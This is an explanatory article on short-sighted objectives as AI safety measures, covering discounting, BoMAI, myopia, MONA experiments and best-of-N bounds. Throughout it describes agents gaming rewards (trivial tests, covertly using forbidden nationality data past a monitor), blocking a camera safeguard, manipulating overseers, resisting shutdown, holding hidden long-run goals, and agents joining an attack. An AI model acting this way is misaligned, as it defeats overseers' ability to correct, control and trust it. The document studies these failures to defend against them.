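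If developers also cap the size of rewards, a steep discount works almost like a cut-off. When no reward exceeds 1, all rewards from step n onwards are together worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), or about two millionths for γ = 0.5 and n = 20. This is too little to affect most choices, but later rewards still decide between two plans whose early rewards are tied.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera robot can earn an honest reward of 1 at step 6, after which the camera switches it off. It can instead block the camera first and earn 1 at step 14 and another 1 at step 20. The honest plan is worth γ⁶, and blocking the camera is worth γ¹⁴ + γ²⁰. Dividing both by γ⁶ shows that the honest plan is worth more when γ⁸ + γ¹⁴ is below 1, which is true for γ below about 0.937, or a discount horizon shorter than about 16 steps. The table gives discounted values as multiples of the honest plan's value.

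| Objective | Honest plan | Blocking the camera |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.004 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1 | 1.79 |
| Cut-off after step 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off after step 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut-off after step 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off after step 20 | 1 | 2 |

If the reward at step 14 were 100 instead of 1, the honest plan would score higher only if γ were below about 0.56, which gives a discount horizon of little more than two steps. The cut-off after step 10 would work as well as before. A developer who uses a discount therefore needs to know how large the rewards from getting around a safeguard could be, as well as how late they come. With a cut-off, only the timing matters, but the timing can change too, for example if someone leaves a block in the bottom row.

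Developers can fix the cut-off at the end of an episode, a self-contained stretch of activity after which the count of rewards restarts, or let it move with the planner so that the next N steps always count, as in Holtman's design. A moving cut-off is weaker because a payoff that was too distant to count at the start can begin to influence the planner later. For example, a ten-step window already reaches step 14 when the planner is at step 4.

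A shorter horizon can be less safe than a longer one, as a small example by Samiei and colleagues shows. An agent can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or right for rewards of 0, 50 and −50 at successive steps. With discount factor γ, going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents both go left. Those in between go right, because they give a lot of weight to the gain and much less to the later loss. If the 50 is the profit from circumventing a safeguard and the −50 is the penalty when overseers discover it, moderately shortening a long horizon can make the planner more likely to circumvent the safeguard.

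### Power at different discount rates

Many AI safety researchers expect capable planners to seek resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this expectation in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with theorems, some of which depend on the discount rate.

One definition of a state's power is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best the agent can do from that state. The definition leaves out the reward for the current state and multiplies the rest by (1 − γ)/γ, so that results for different discount rates γ are comparable. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take the reward there. If the agent can stay or move to one other state for good, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

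In a third kind of state, the agent can visit one other state but must come straight back. The power of this state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for γ near 0 to 7/12 for γ near 1. For a short-sighted agent, a choice at the next step is as good as a permanent one, but a far-sighted agent gains less from it because the benefit doesn't last.

Some of the theorems hold at every discount rate. Suppose one action leaves the agent a copy of all the options that another action would, and perhaps more. Under some further conditions, the first action then tends to bring more power and to be optimal. "Tends to" means that if we take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. Shortening the discount horizon does not remove this tendency, though Turner and colleagues note that few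 environments have the exact symmetry these theorems require.

The result most relevant to off-switches covers many more environments, but only for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends to end up where it has more ways to continue indefinitely. Switching it off usually traps it in a single state, so for most reward functions it avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. If all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, it is no more likely to choose an action that keeps its options open than one that doesn't.

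The broadest argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown applies to the most far-sighted ones, which gives some support to short objectives. However, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that greedier agents "might tend to" gather short-term power, just as far-sighted ones might gather long-term power. A theorem in the thesis shows that when γ = 0, moves are predictable and rewards are random and independent, the action that brings the most power leads to the state with the most possible next states. The theorem does not prove that greedy agents take that action. Turner's suggestion is still plausible for agents that are short-sighted but not completely greedy. For a software agent, short-term power might be a permission it can use immediately.

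These theorems all concern optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent observes fully. They also weight every shuffled reward function equally, whereas developers choose their reward functions with some care. Because the theorems assume an endless future, they do not directly cover a planner with a hard cut-off after, say, a thousand steps.

### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent with a hard cut-off on how far ahead it looks. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize the total reward for the current episode. The episode ends if the operator leaves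 the room.

The cut-off and the sealed room are both necessary. If an episode lasted a week and the agent had an internet connection, it would ignore next month's rewards, but it could still get someone outside to interfere with the rewards it will receive on Friday. The room prevents this because the agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the episode's rewards. The cut-off is needed because an agent that cared about later episodes could use the operator to arrange something outside that increases its rewards in one of them.

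Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor. The mentor occasionally takes over for a whole episode, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it, but the probability of a takeover falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent's initial set of hypotheses includes the true description of its environment and of the mentor's behaviour. Guaranteeing this requires an enormous set, such as all computable functions, and the agent would need to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. So nobody can build BoMAI as specified, but its designers hope that its safety features will carry over to agents that people can build.

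Safety needs a separate proof because the agent acts on its most probable model of the world, which may be wrong. A model that falsely linked the episode's rewards to later events in the outside world would give the agent a reason to influence those events. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) shows that the agent's model eventually reflects that intervening in the outside world does not affect its rewards. The result requires a prior that restricts how much information a model can store, and a formal assumption that the paper supports with some empirical evidence but does not prove. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it does not cover early episodes.

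BoMAI can do any task that fits within an episode and that the operator can judge, such as constructing an argument or proposing a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues speculate that it would far surpass its mentor, and that with enough relevant data it could propose groundbreaking cancer research.

### When circumvention pays within the horizon

The sealed room does not protect the operator, who sits inside it and types in the rewards. If the agent can raise its score by misleading or pressuring the operator before the episode ends, it has a reason to do so. Any objective that covers only a short period leaves this kind of incentive in place.

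*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, gives the example of an agent that cares only about its overseer's immediate approval and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. The paper discusses a remedy called decoupling, in which the overseer judges an action from a state of mind that the action can't influence. Decoupling can never work perfectly, because the overseer has to learn something about the action to judge it, and learning about it can itself alter the overseer's state of mind.

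Suppose the agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, an example Xu and Hubinger adapted from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer can't predict the novel's effects without reading it, and the propaganda may persuade an overseer who does read it. If the overseer rejects every plan whose effects are unclear, the agent can take only actions with immediate, easily explained benefits, which makes it much less useful.

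Developers could shorten the horizon further, to a single action. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses the term "fitness-seekers" for a category that includes AI systems that pursue reward for its own sake. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that these systems may be less likely to take over if they care only about the return on their current action than if they care about a whole episode. Both kinds would typically behave the same way, so the more short-sighted ones would be just as useful.

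But somebody has to work out the return on a single action. Ngo's main objection, in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), is that this feedback has to reflect the action's long-run consequences if the agent is to do well on long tasks, and that the agent then has to think about those consequences too. The mathematics supports this. Suppose each step's score equals the discounted value of the best that can follow from it, with γ = 0.99. A planner with γ = 0 that maximizes this score will make the same choices as a planner with γ = 0.99 that maximizes the original rewards, so in the camera example it will block the camera. Its objective formally covers only one step, but the score for that step already includes the value of what comes later.

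The best reply is probably that a step's score need not equal the value of the best outcome that could follow it. An overseer who recognizes the robot's plan can give a low score to the first step towards blocking the camera, which is the idea behind MONA. Safety then depends on the overseer's foresight as well as the planner's short planning horizon.

### Short-sighted training and long-run goals

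The discussion so far has assumed that developers specify the planner's objective, but in learned systems they specify only what training rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and warns that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known example of an agent learning a different goal from the intended one. The agent was rewarded in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, because nothing in training distinguished the two. Similarly, if training never makes a system choose between reward in the current episode and success later on, the system may learn to care about either.

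In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls goals about what happens after a training episode "beyond-episode goals". A system with such a goal might behave well during training in order to achieve something afterwards. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) uses the term "instrumental reward-seeking" for cases where a model reasons that it should please its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Such a model could earn just as much reward in training as a system that really is short-sighted, in which case training would not favor one over the other.

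Developers can try to distinguish short-sighted agents from agents with long-run goals by training them in situations where pursuing a long-run goal lowers an agent's reward in the current episode. Xu and Hubinger describe a simple test in which an agent can press a button to gain a reward of 1 in the current episode but lose 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent presses it. Ordinary training with separate episodes would never distinguish the two kinds of agent, because nothing an agent does in one episode affects its rewards in another.

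David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike used a related test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They found that adding an outer training loop could restore far-sighted behaviour in agents whose own training was short-sighted. The button game shows how this can happen. An agent that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 per episode after the first, and one that never presses gets 0. The inner training counts only the 1, so it favours pressing. But an outer loop that trains several agents side by side, and keeps copying the ones with the highest total over many episodes, will favour agents that don't press. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that did best over a month may be running an outer loop of this kind without realizing it.

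A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient training, a standard method that adjusts the probabilities of individual actions, rewards defection in prisoner's dilemmas. Collusion between episodes would therefore be a concern mainly when developers also select among whole agents. Another, more pessimistic comment argues that behavioural incentives are unlikely to produce reliable short-sightedness, at least until researchers better understand which kinds of systems training tends to favour.

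Xu and Hubinger also show that a truly short-sighted agent may refuse to press the button if it reasons cleverly enough. It might assume that its counterparts in other episodes think exactly as it does, so if it presses, the previous one will have pressed too, leaving it 9 points worse off than if none of them had pressed. Or it may be unsure when it is acting. Suppose that pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000 instead of from the next one. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is one of those later agents, its expected loss from pressing exceeds the 1 point it gains.

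In these cases the agent sacrifices nothing it cares about, so a shorter horizon would not help. Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent never reasons in this way. A natural candidate is causal decision theory, which considers only what the agent's choice can cause. But agents that follow it do worse in many such situations, so a capable one would have reason to change how it makes decisions. BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, which might help when an agent is uncertain about when or where it is acting. But a commenter points out that this does not help if the agent thinks it is *probably* in a simulation.

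Knowing that a system is short-sighted is never enough to establish that it is safe, because any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. For example, an agent could have the purely short-sighted goal of not pressing the button.

### Training over a week or a month

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks short training episodes make catastrophic misalignment less likely. Speaking for himself on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, he said developers might easily train AI systems to be deceptive by accident, but won't run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes. He expects episodes to last "a week or a month at most", so by default a system should learn to take whatever opportunities raise its score by the end of the episode. Taking over the world would be worthwhile only for a system with much longer-term goals.

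The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, puts the present limit at a week in his summary of the episode, but the range in the transcript goes up to a month and is a forecast. That forecast may need revising as AI systems take on longer jobs. OpenAI has already described models that can work on their own for days or weeks. But a developer can train a system on short episodes and then run it for much longer, so we can't infer the length of the training episodes from the length of these jobs.

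Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, and only denies that we should expect it by default. That seems reasonable as a claim about the burden of proof. However, a system that seeks reward as a means to a later goal would also look like a short-term reward-seeker, so observing the behaviour Shah predicts would not show whether the system has a later goal.

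Even if Shah is right, his argument is only a reason to expect fewer schemes that take years to pay off. A week is ample time for quicker schemes to get around ordinary safeguards, and Shah himself expects systems trained this way to engage in reward hacking.

Long-run goals could also arise after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how one copy of an otherwise short-sighted system might acquire an ambitious goal while in use, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. The goal might then spread to other copies through persistent memory or shared context, in which case it would need to arise only once. Short-sighted systems might also serve someone else's long-run goal. Because many of them are satisfied by so little, a person or another AI that wanted to take power could win them over with small immediate rewards.

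## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A short-sighted agent can't do long tasks without guidance about which steps are promising. If that guidance reflects the best outcome that could follow each step, the agent will act as if it were far-sighted and circumvent the same safeguards that a far-sighted agent would. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, takes the guidance from an overseer's judgement instead. Developers train the agent on one step at a time, and the score for each step includes how useful the overseer expects it to be later.

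### From the whole episode to a single step

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards actions that maximize the discounted sum of rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

up to the end of the episode. Training therefore reinforces an early action that leads to a large reward later, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

Purely short-sighted training keeps only r₀, the reward for the current step. This removes the connection, but it often leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. The camera robot, for instance, earns nothing for walking towards a block. MONA therefore adds an approval term A and maximizes

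r₀ + A,

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

An intermediate version, called M-step myopia, counts the rewards of the next M steps as well as the approval. With M = 3, the agent maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + A. With M = 1, this is MONA, and as M grows towards the length of the episode it approaches ordinary training. The window of M steps moves forward with each step, so a reward just beyond it can still have an indirect effect. That reward will influence the agent's next action, which affects the rewards that count now. Farquhar's team finds this effect hard to predict but thinks it is probably less dangerous than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

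A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a step can be as small as a mouse click or as large as several pages of text. MONA shortens the objective horizon used in training but doesn't limit how far the agent can look ahead or how much computation it can use. The agent may be able to work out a long reward hack, but training gives it no reason to carry one out.

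Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for tests that are too easy. The program then earns 0.7 on thorough tests, because it fails some of them, and 1 on easy ones. With no discounting, ordinary training favours the easy tests, because their total reward is 1.08 rather than 0.79. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward, so it favours the thorough tests, which earn 0.09 rather than 0.08.

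### What the theorem covers

The central theorem in *MONA* identifies what an agent has a control incentive on, meaning what it could set directly to get a higher score. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has control incentives on every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has them only on the immediate result of its action and on the reward and approval it gets for that action.

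The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its action through X to something that counts in its score. In MONA's diagram, later rewards don't count towards the score for the current action, and nothing that does count depends on them. No such chain therefore runs through later rewards, and the theorem follows almost immediately.

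The result depends on the diagram being accurate. If an overseer waits to see how things turn out before approving an action, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states. Even when the diagram is accurate, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

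The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent with a window of M steps finding a longer hack by accident, which can happen if the preparations score well within the window. Farquhar's team considers this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks. As with any short-sighted training, the agent may also end up with long-run goals that the training never rewarded.

### Two experiments with language models

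The team tested MONA in three environments built to provoke multi-step reward hacks, which work only when at least two steps are combined. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model Google released in 2024. In these two, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first.

In the first environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instructions to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500.

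After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did much better on those tests. This was true across ten runs of each method.

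The improvement started from an artificially low level. The model was already good at such problems, so the team had instructed it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for learning. The team thinks this subtly affected what the agent explored and learned.

It is also unclear why MONA worked here. Trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would have given the agent no reason to avoid them. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), co-author David Lindner said the rater probably scored broader tests somewhat higher despite its instructions. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner defended the setup as a reasonable model of a human overseer, who may not be able to judge the tests properly but will find it odd to see the same one ten times. That seems fair, but it means MONA needs an overseer who at least slightly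 prefers the honest approach. If the overseer is indifferent, the outcome depends on what the model already tends to do.

In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The agent was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The agent scored +1 for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for a mismatch, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

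The agent given ordinary training scored well above 0.4, so it had learned to use the forbidden information. The team confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which greatly reduced the agent's score. The monitor almost never detected that the agent was using this information. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

The approval in this experiment gave the agent little guidance because it depended only on whether the summary mentioned nationality. Nothing rewarded the agent for including useful facts. Lindner suggested that the agent included them anyway because the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, and said the overseer would then also have to reward relevance.

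### Between failing and cheating

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a version of Armstrong's camera problem on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves and ends early if the camera sees a box go in. Here the team could vary M, the number of steps the agent optimized over, from 1 to 50 and calculate the best behaviour for each value exactly.

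To simulate an overseer, the team computed an honest policy that pushes in exactly one box. An action's approval was the reward this policy could expect to earn if it took over after that action. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the honest policy would never push in a second box and so would get no extra reward from a blocked camera.

With perfect approval, the agent did the job properly when M was 1. As M increased, it began to block the camera and push in both boxes, first from the starting positions where this takes the fewest moves. When M was large enough, it always did this.

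The team then added random noise to the approval. After that, an agent with a very short horizon failed to get even one box into the hole. An agent with a longer horizon did what the designers wanted, but one with an even longer horizon blocked the camera. In the interview with Filan, Lindner said the usable range of horizons with noisy approval was roughly 5 to 15 steps.

The upper end of this range depends on how many moves lie between starting to block the camera and collecting the second reward, which noise in the approval hardly changes. The lower end depends on how far the agent has to look ahead to make up for bad approval. A wasted move usually reduces the honest policy's return by only 0.01 or 0.02, so even moderate noise can hide the difference between a good move and a useless one. An agent that looks far enough ahead will see the reward of 1 without relying on approval. As approval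 gets worse, the lower end rises and the range narrows, and with bad enough approval it could disappear.

This range is the method's safety margin. Its upper limit has to be low enough to prevent cheating from the starting position where cheating is easiest, and nobody may have identified that position. The team also tested a version with four partly see-through boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started cheating. But the team notes that in practice developers won't know how complex the easiest reward hack is, so they will have to choose a cautious horizon.

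Bad approval can be worse than none. An agent with very noisy approval was worse at avoiding the trick than one with no approval, though the agent without approval needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Random noise is a fairly mild error. An overseer who consistently favoured moves that happen to prepare a hack would probably do more harm, but the team didn't test this. Lindner expected such biases to be rare but called it an open question.

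MONA also worked with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm, when the approval was perfect. In one test, the network started out blocking the camera every time, and MONA taught it the intended behaviour about as quickly as it taught a new network. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from cheating, rather than merely keeping it from discovering the trick.

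### When approval depends on results

Calculating approval automatically, by having another model finish the task and scoring the result, would be convenient. The team tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which didn't learn during the experiment, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the agent's approval. The agent's own later decisions no longer affected its approval, but nationality began to influence the outcome again.

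In terms of the theorem, the frozen model's decision lies on a chain of arrows from the summary to the approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control that decision, and can do so by changing what it writes, even if the frozen model doesn't intend anything.

The approval in Camera Dropbox was also an expected result under a fixed policy, but it was safe because the honest robot never pushes in a second box, whatever the agent has done to prepare for it. The frozen loan model, by contrast, could fail to detect a reward hack that the agent had begun, and complete it. So when developers use another model to calculate approval, safety depends on whether that model could make the same mistake.

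*MONA* ranks six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer gets the prediction from a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team.
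4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the result determines the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result determines the approval.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates approval from the result just as ordinary training would.

The first method is very restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for starting anything the overseer couldn't complete. Farquhar's team expects the second to be the right choice in many cases, since people can often judge a plan they could not have carried out. The last is ordinary reinforcement learning. The fifth gives the agent much the same incentives as the last if the simulator is perfect. An imperfect simulator at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. The team based the ranking on reasoning and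 a few small experiments, and left it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting.

With the third method, better forecasts can make things worse. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high forecast and approve the summary.

Filan argued that the danger generally arises when an overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the action on that account, and one who sees exactly how the reward will come about can reject it. For example, an agent might propose handing part of its job to a company or another program, and the overseer might be confident that the job will meet its specification without knowing how it will be done.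 Lindner agreed that approving such a plan lets the final result influence the approval again. He thought overseers would rarely be in this position, but said the team had no general solution.

### Approval learned from data

In the camera experiments, the team could calculate perfect approval because it already had a policy that did the job properly. Real overseers would have to rely on something less exact, such as a model trained on examples. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this on the same small grid, training one simple classifier to estimate the probability of the intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability of reward hacking. The difference between the two probabilities served as approval.

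| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the results of its runs but don't independently replicate them. Only the last row comes from Heath's own training runs. That agent never blocked the camera, but it failed to do its job about 88 percent of the time.

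The zero in the last row is weak evidence about safety. The agent had 1,536 training steps, about 30 full-length episodes, while the original runs had around a million steps. None of Heath's pilot runs had more than 3,072, and most settings had only a single run. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the camera trick. As Heath acknowledges, longer training might make the agent competent, or might bring the reward hacking back. The comparison also doesn't separate the performance lost to the learned approval from the performance lost to the short training.

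### Choosing the size of a step

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. For example, a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear in a single reply. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, which it could do in the second step alone. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. The team hopes that single-step hacks are easier to spot and fix, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less opportunity to reach situations that people don't understand.

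The size of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps. *MONA* advises keeping steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner gave the example of an agent on a research task. Developers might let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, rather than let it work for a day and judge the result. A stronger agent can do more harm in an hour, so steps may have to shrink as agents improve. Better tools could partly offset this by letting overseers evaluate longer steps.

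For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar's team recommended closer monitoring as a first step, rather than MONA. The team thought these systems had limited potential for harm and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. It made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection. This advice depends on how capable and closely supervised the systems are, so it may not apply to later ones.

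Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings already do something similar to MONA, since they typically optimize each reply separately, as Lindner pointed out. MONA would extend this to agents that take many actions in a row. The team had wanted to demonstrate MONA on more realistic tasks, but at the time it could hardly get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Lindner expected this to be much easier by mid-2025. There still seems to be no published test of MONA on a large model doing long, realistic jobs.

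### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* uses this move as an example of what the method gives up. An agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer who couldn't see the point of it would not approve it. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, however, a move that nobody understands may equally well be a reward hack.

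MONA can still produce agents that are better than their overseers. If approval for an action is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, the agent picks the action that would leave the expert best placed. The paper proves that such an agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, assuming perfect optimization, but doesn't establish how much more. Lindner was optimistic because he often recognizes good research proposals that he would never have come up with himself.

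Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Lee Sedol and the commentators didn't dismiss the move, and with some thought they could more or less see what it was for. Some of the new openings that Go programs discovered were harder to understand. Go games usually last around 200 moves, but looking about ten moves ahead was often enough to show why these openings worked. If that is typical, an overseer who looks a modest distance ahead could approve many moves that at first seem wrong.

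Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a second program that plays like a good amateur, and seeing how much stronger the first program becomes than the second. Filan thought a graduate student could plausibly do it, though it would need a lot of computing power. Lindner liked the idea and said such systems are no longer that hard to train, and that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist.

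## Few candidates and little computing

Unlike MONA, limits on breadth and computing are effective only if the planner never comes up with a circumvention. For breadth, a short calculation shows how likely that is.

### The best of N plans

Many systems generate N candidate plans, score them all, and carry out the one with the highest score. Let p be the probability that a single candidate contains a circumvention of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. If the candidates are independent, the chance that none of them contains one is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

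1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np.

The limit Np comes from the rule that the chance of at least one of several things happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. It holds even if the candidates are not independent. Since the planner can't carry out a plan it hasn't generated, the chance that it circumvents the safeguard is also at most Np, even if a circumvention would score far higher than any other plan.

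If p is one in a million and the planner compares 100 candidates, the chance is at most one in ten thousand per request. Over a million requests, that still allows about 100 circumventions. If p is one in a thousand, 100 candidates give a 9.5 percent chance on a single request.

Narrowing the search reduces the risk rather slowly. Going from 100 candidates to 10 lowers the bound by a factor of ten. In a blind search with ten options at each step, adding one step to the shortest circumvention path has the same effect.

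The bound is reliable only if the estimate of p is. Testing three million independent candidates without finding a circumvention would put p below one in a million with 95 percent confidence, but only for the mix of tasks that developers tested. An average can also hide a few dangerous requests. Suppose p is one in a thousand for one request in every thousand and zero for the rest. The average is then one in a million, but each dangerous request still carries the 9.5 percent risk.

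A planner that learns from its failed candidates is harder to bound, because p may rise from one candidate to the next. The limit is then the sum of the successive probabilities. If p starts at one in a million and doubles each time, ten candidates give a limit of about one in a thousand, a hundred times the limit for a constant p.

### Counting every agent and every retry

With a limit of 100 candidates per request, the whole system can still generate more than 100, because people repeat requests, software restarts failed jobs, and many copies of a planner may be working at once. The table shows how this adds up when p is one in a million and the planner chooses a circumvention whenever it generates one.

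| What the developer counts | Plans generated | Chance of at least one circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 100 | 0.01% |
| One request, tried 10 times | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,200 agents, 10 tries each | 1.2 million | 70% |
| A million requests, one try each | 100 million | almost 100% |

To keep the chance for the 1,200 agents down to 1 percent, p would have to be below about one in 120 million.

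Retries also favour circumventions when the honest plans keep failing. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds honestly and one in a thousand succeeds by circumvention. If the software retries until something works, one job in eleven ends in a circumvention. If the job can't be done honestly at all, every job that finishes does so by circumvention.

The calculation assumes that one agent's discovery doesn't help the others. If agents can exchange messages or share a memory, a circumvention that each was unlikely to find becomes an obvious option for all of them once one finds it. In July 2026, some 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A developer therefore needs to limit the chance that any agent in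 the fleet finds a circumvention and, separately, how far it can spread.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner designed not to always choose the best plan it can find. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. The planner, called a *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution, such as the probabilities with which a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10 percent. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that the base distribution allows.

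The safety guarantee follows from how the quantilizer changes the probabilities. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so to make them add up to 1 the quantilizer multiplies each by 1/q. All other actions get zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If each action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost of quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

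where D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The developer doesn't have to know what the costs are. If a person would circumvent a safeguard once in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person does so at most once in ten thousand.

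This is the same limit as for the best of 100 candidates, because choosing the best of N makes any action at most N times as likely. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion of Taylor's idea, best-of-N is simpler to implement and almost as good. But a 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1 percent, while the best of 100 candidates falls outside it about 37 percent of the time. The quantilizer therefore gets more utility for the same limit on expected harm.

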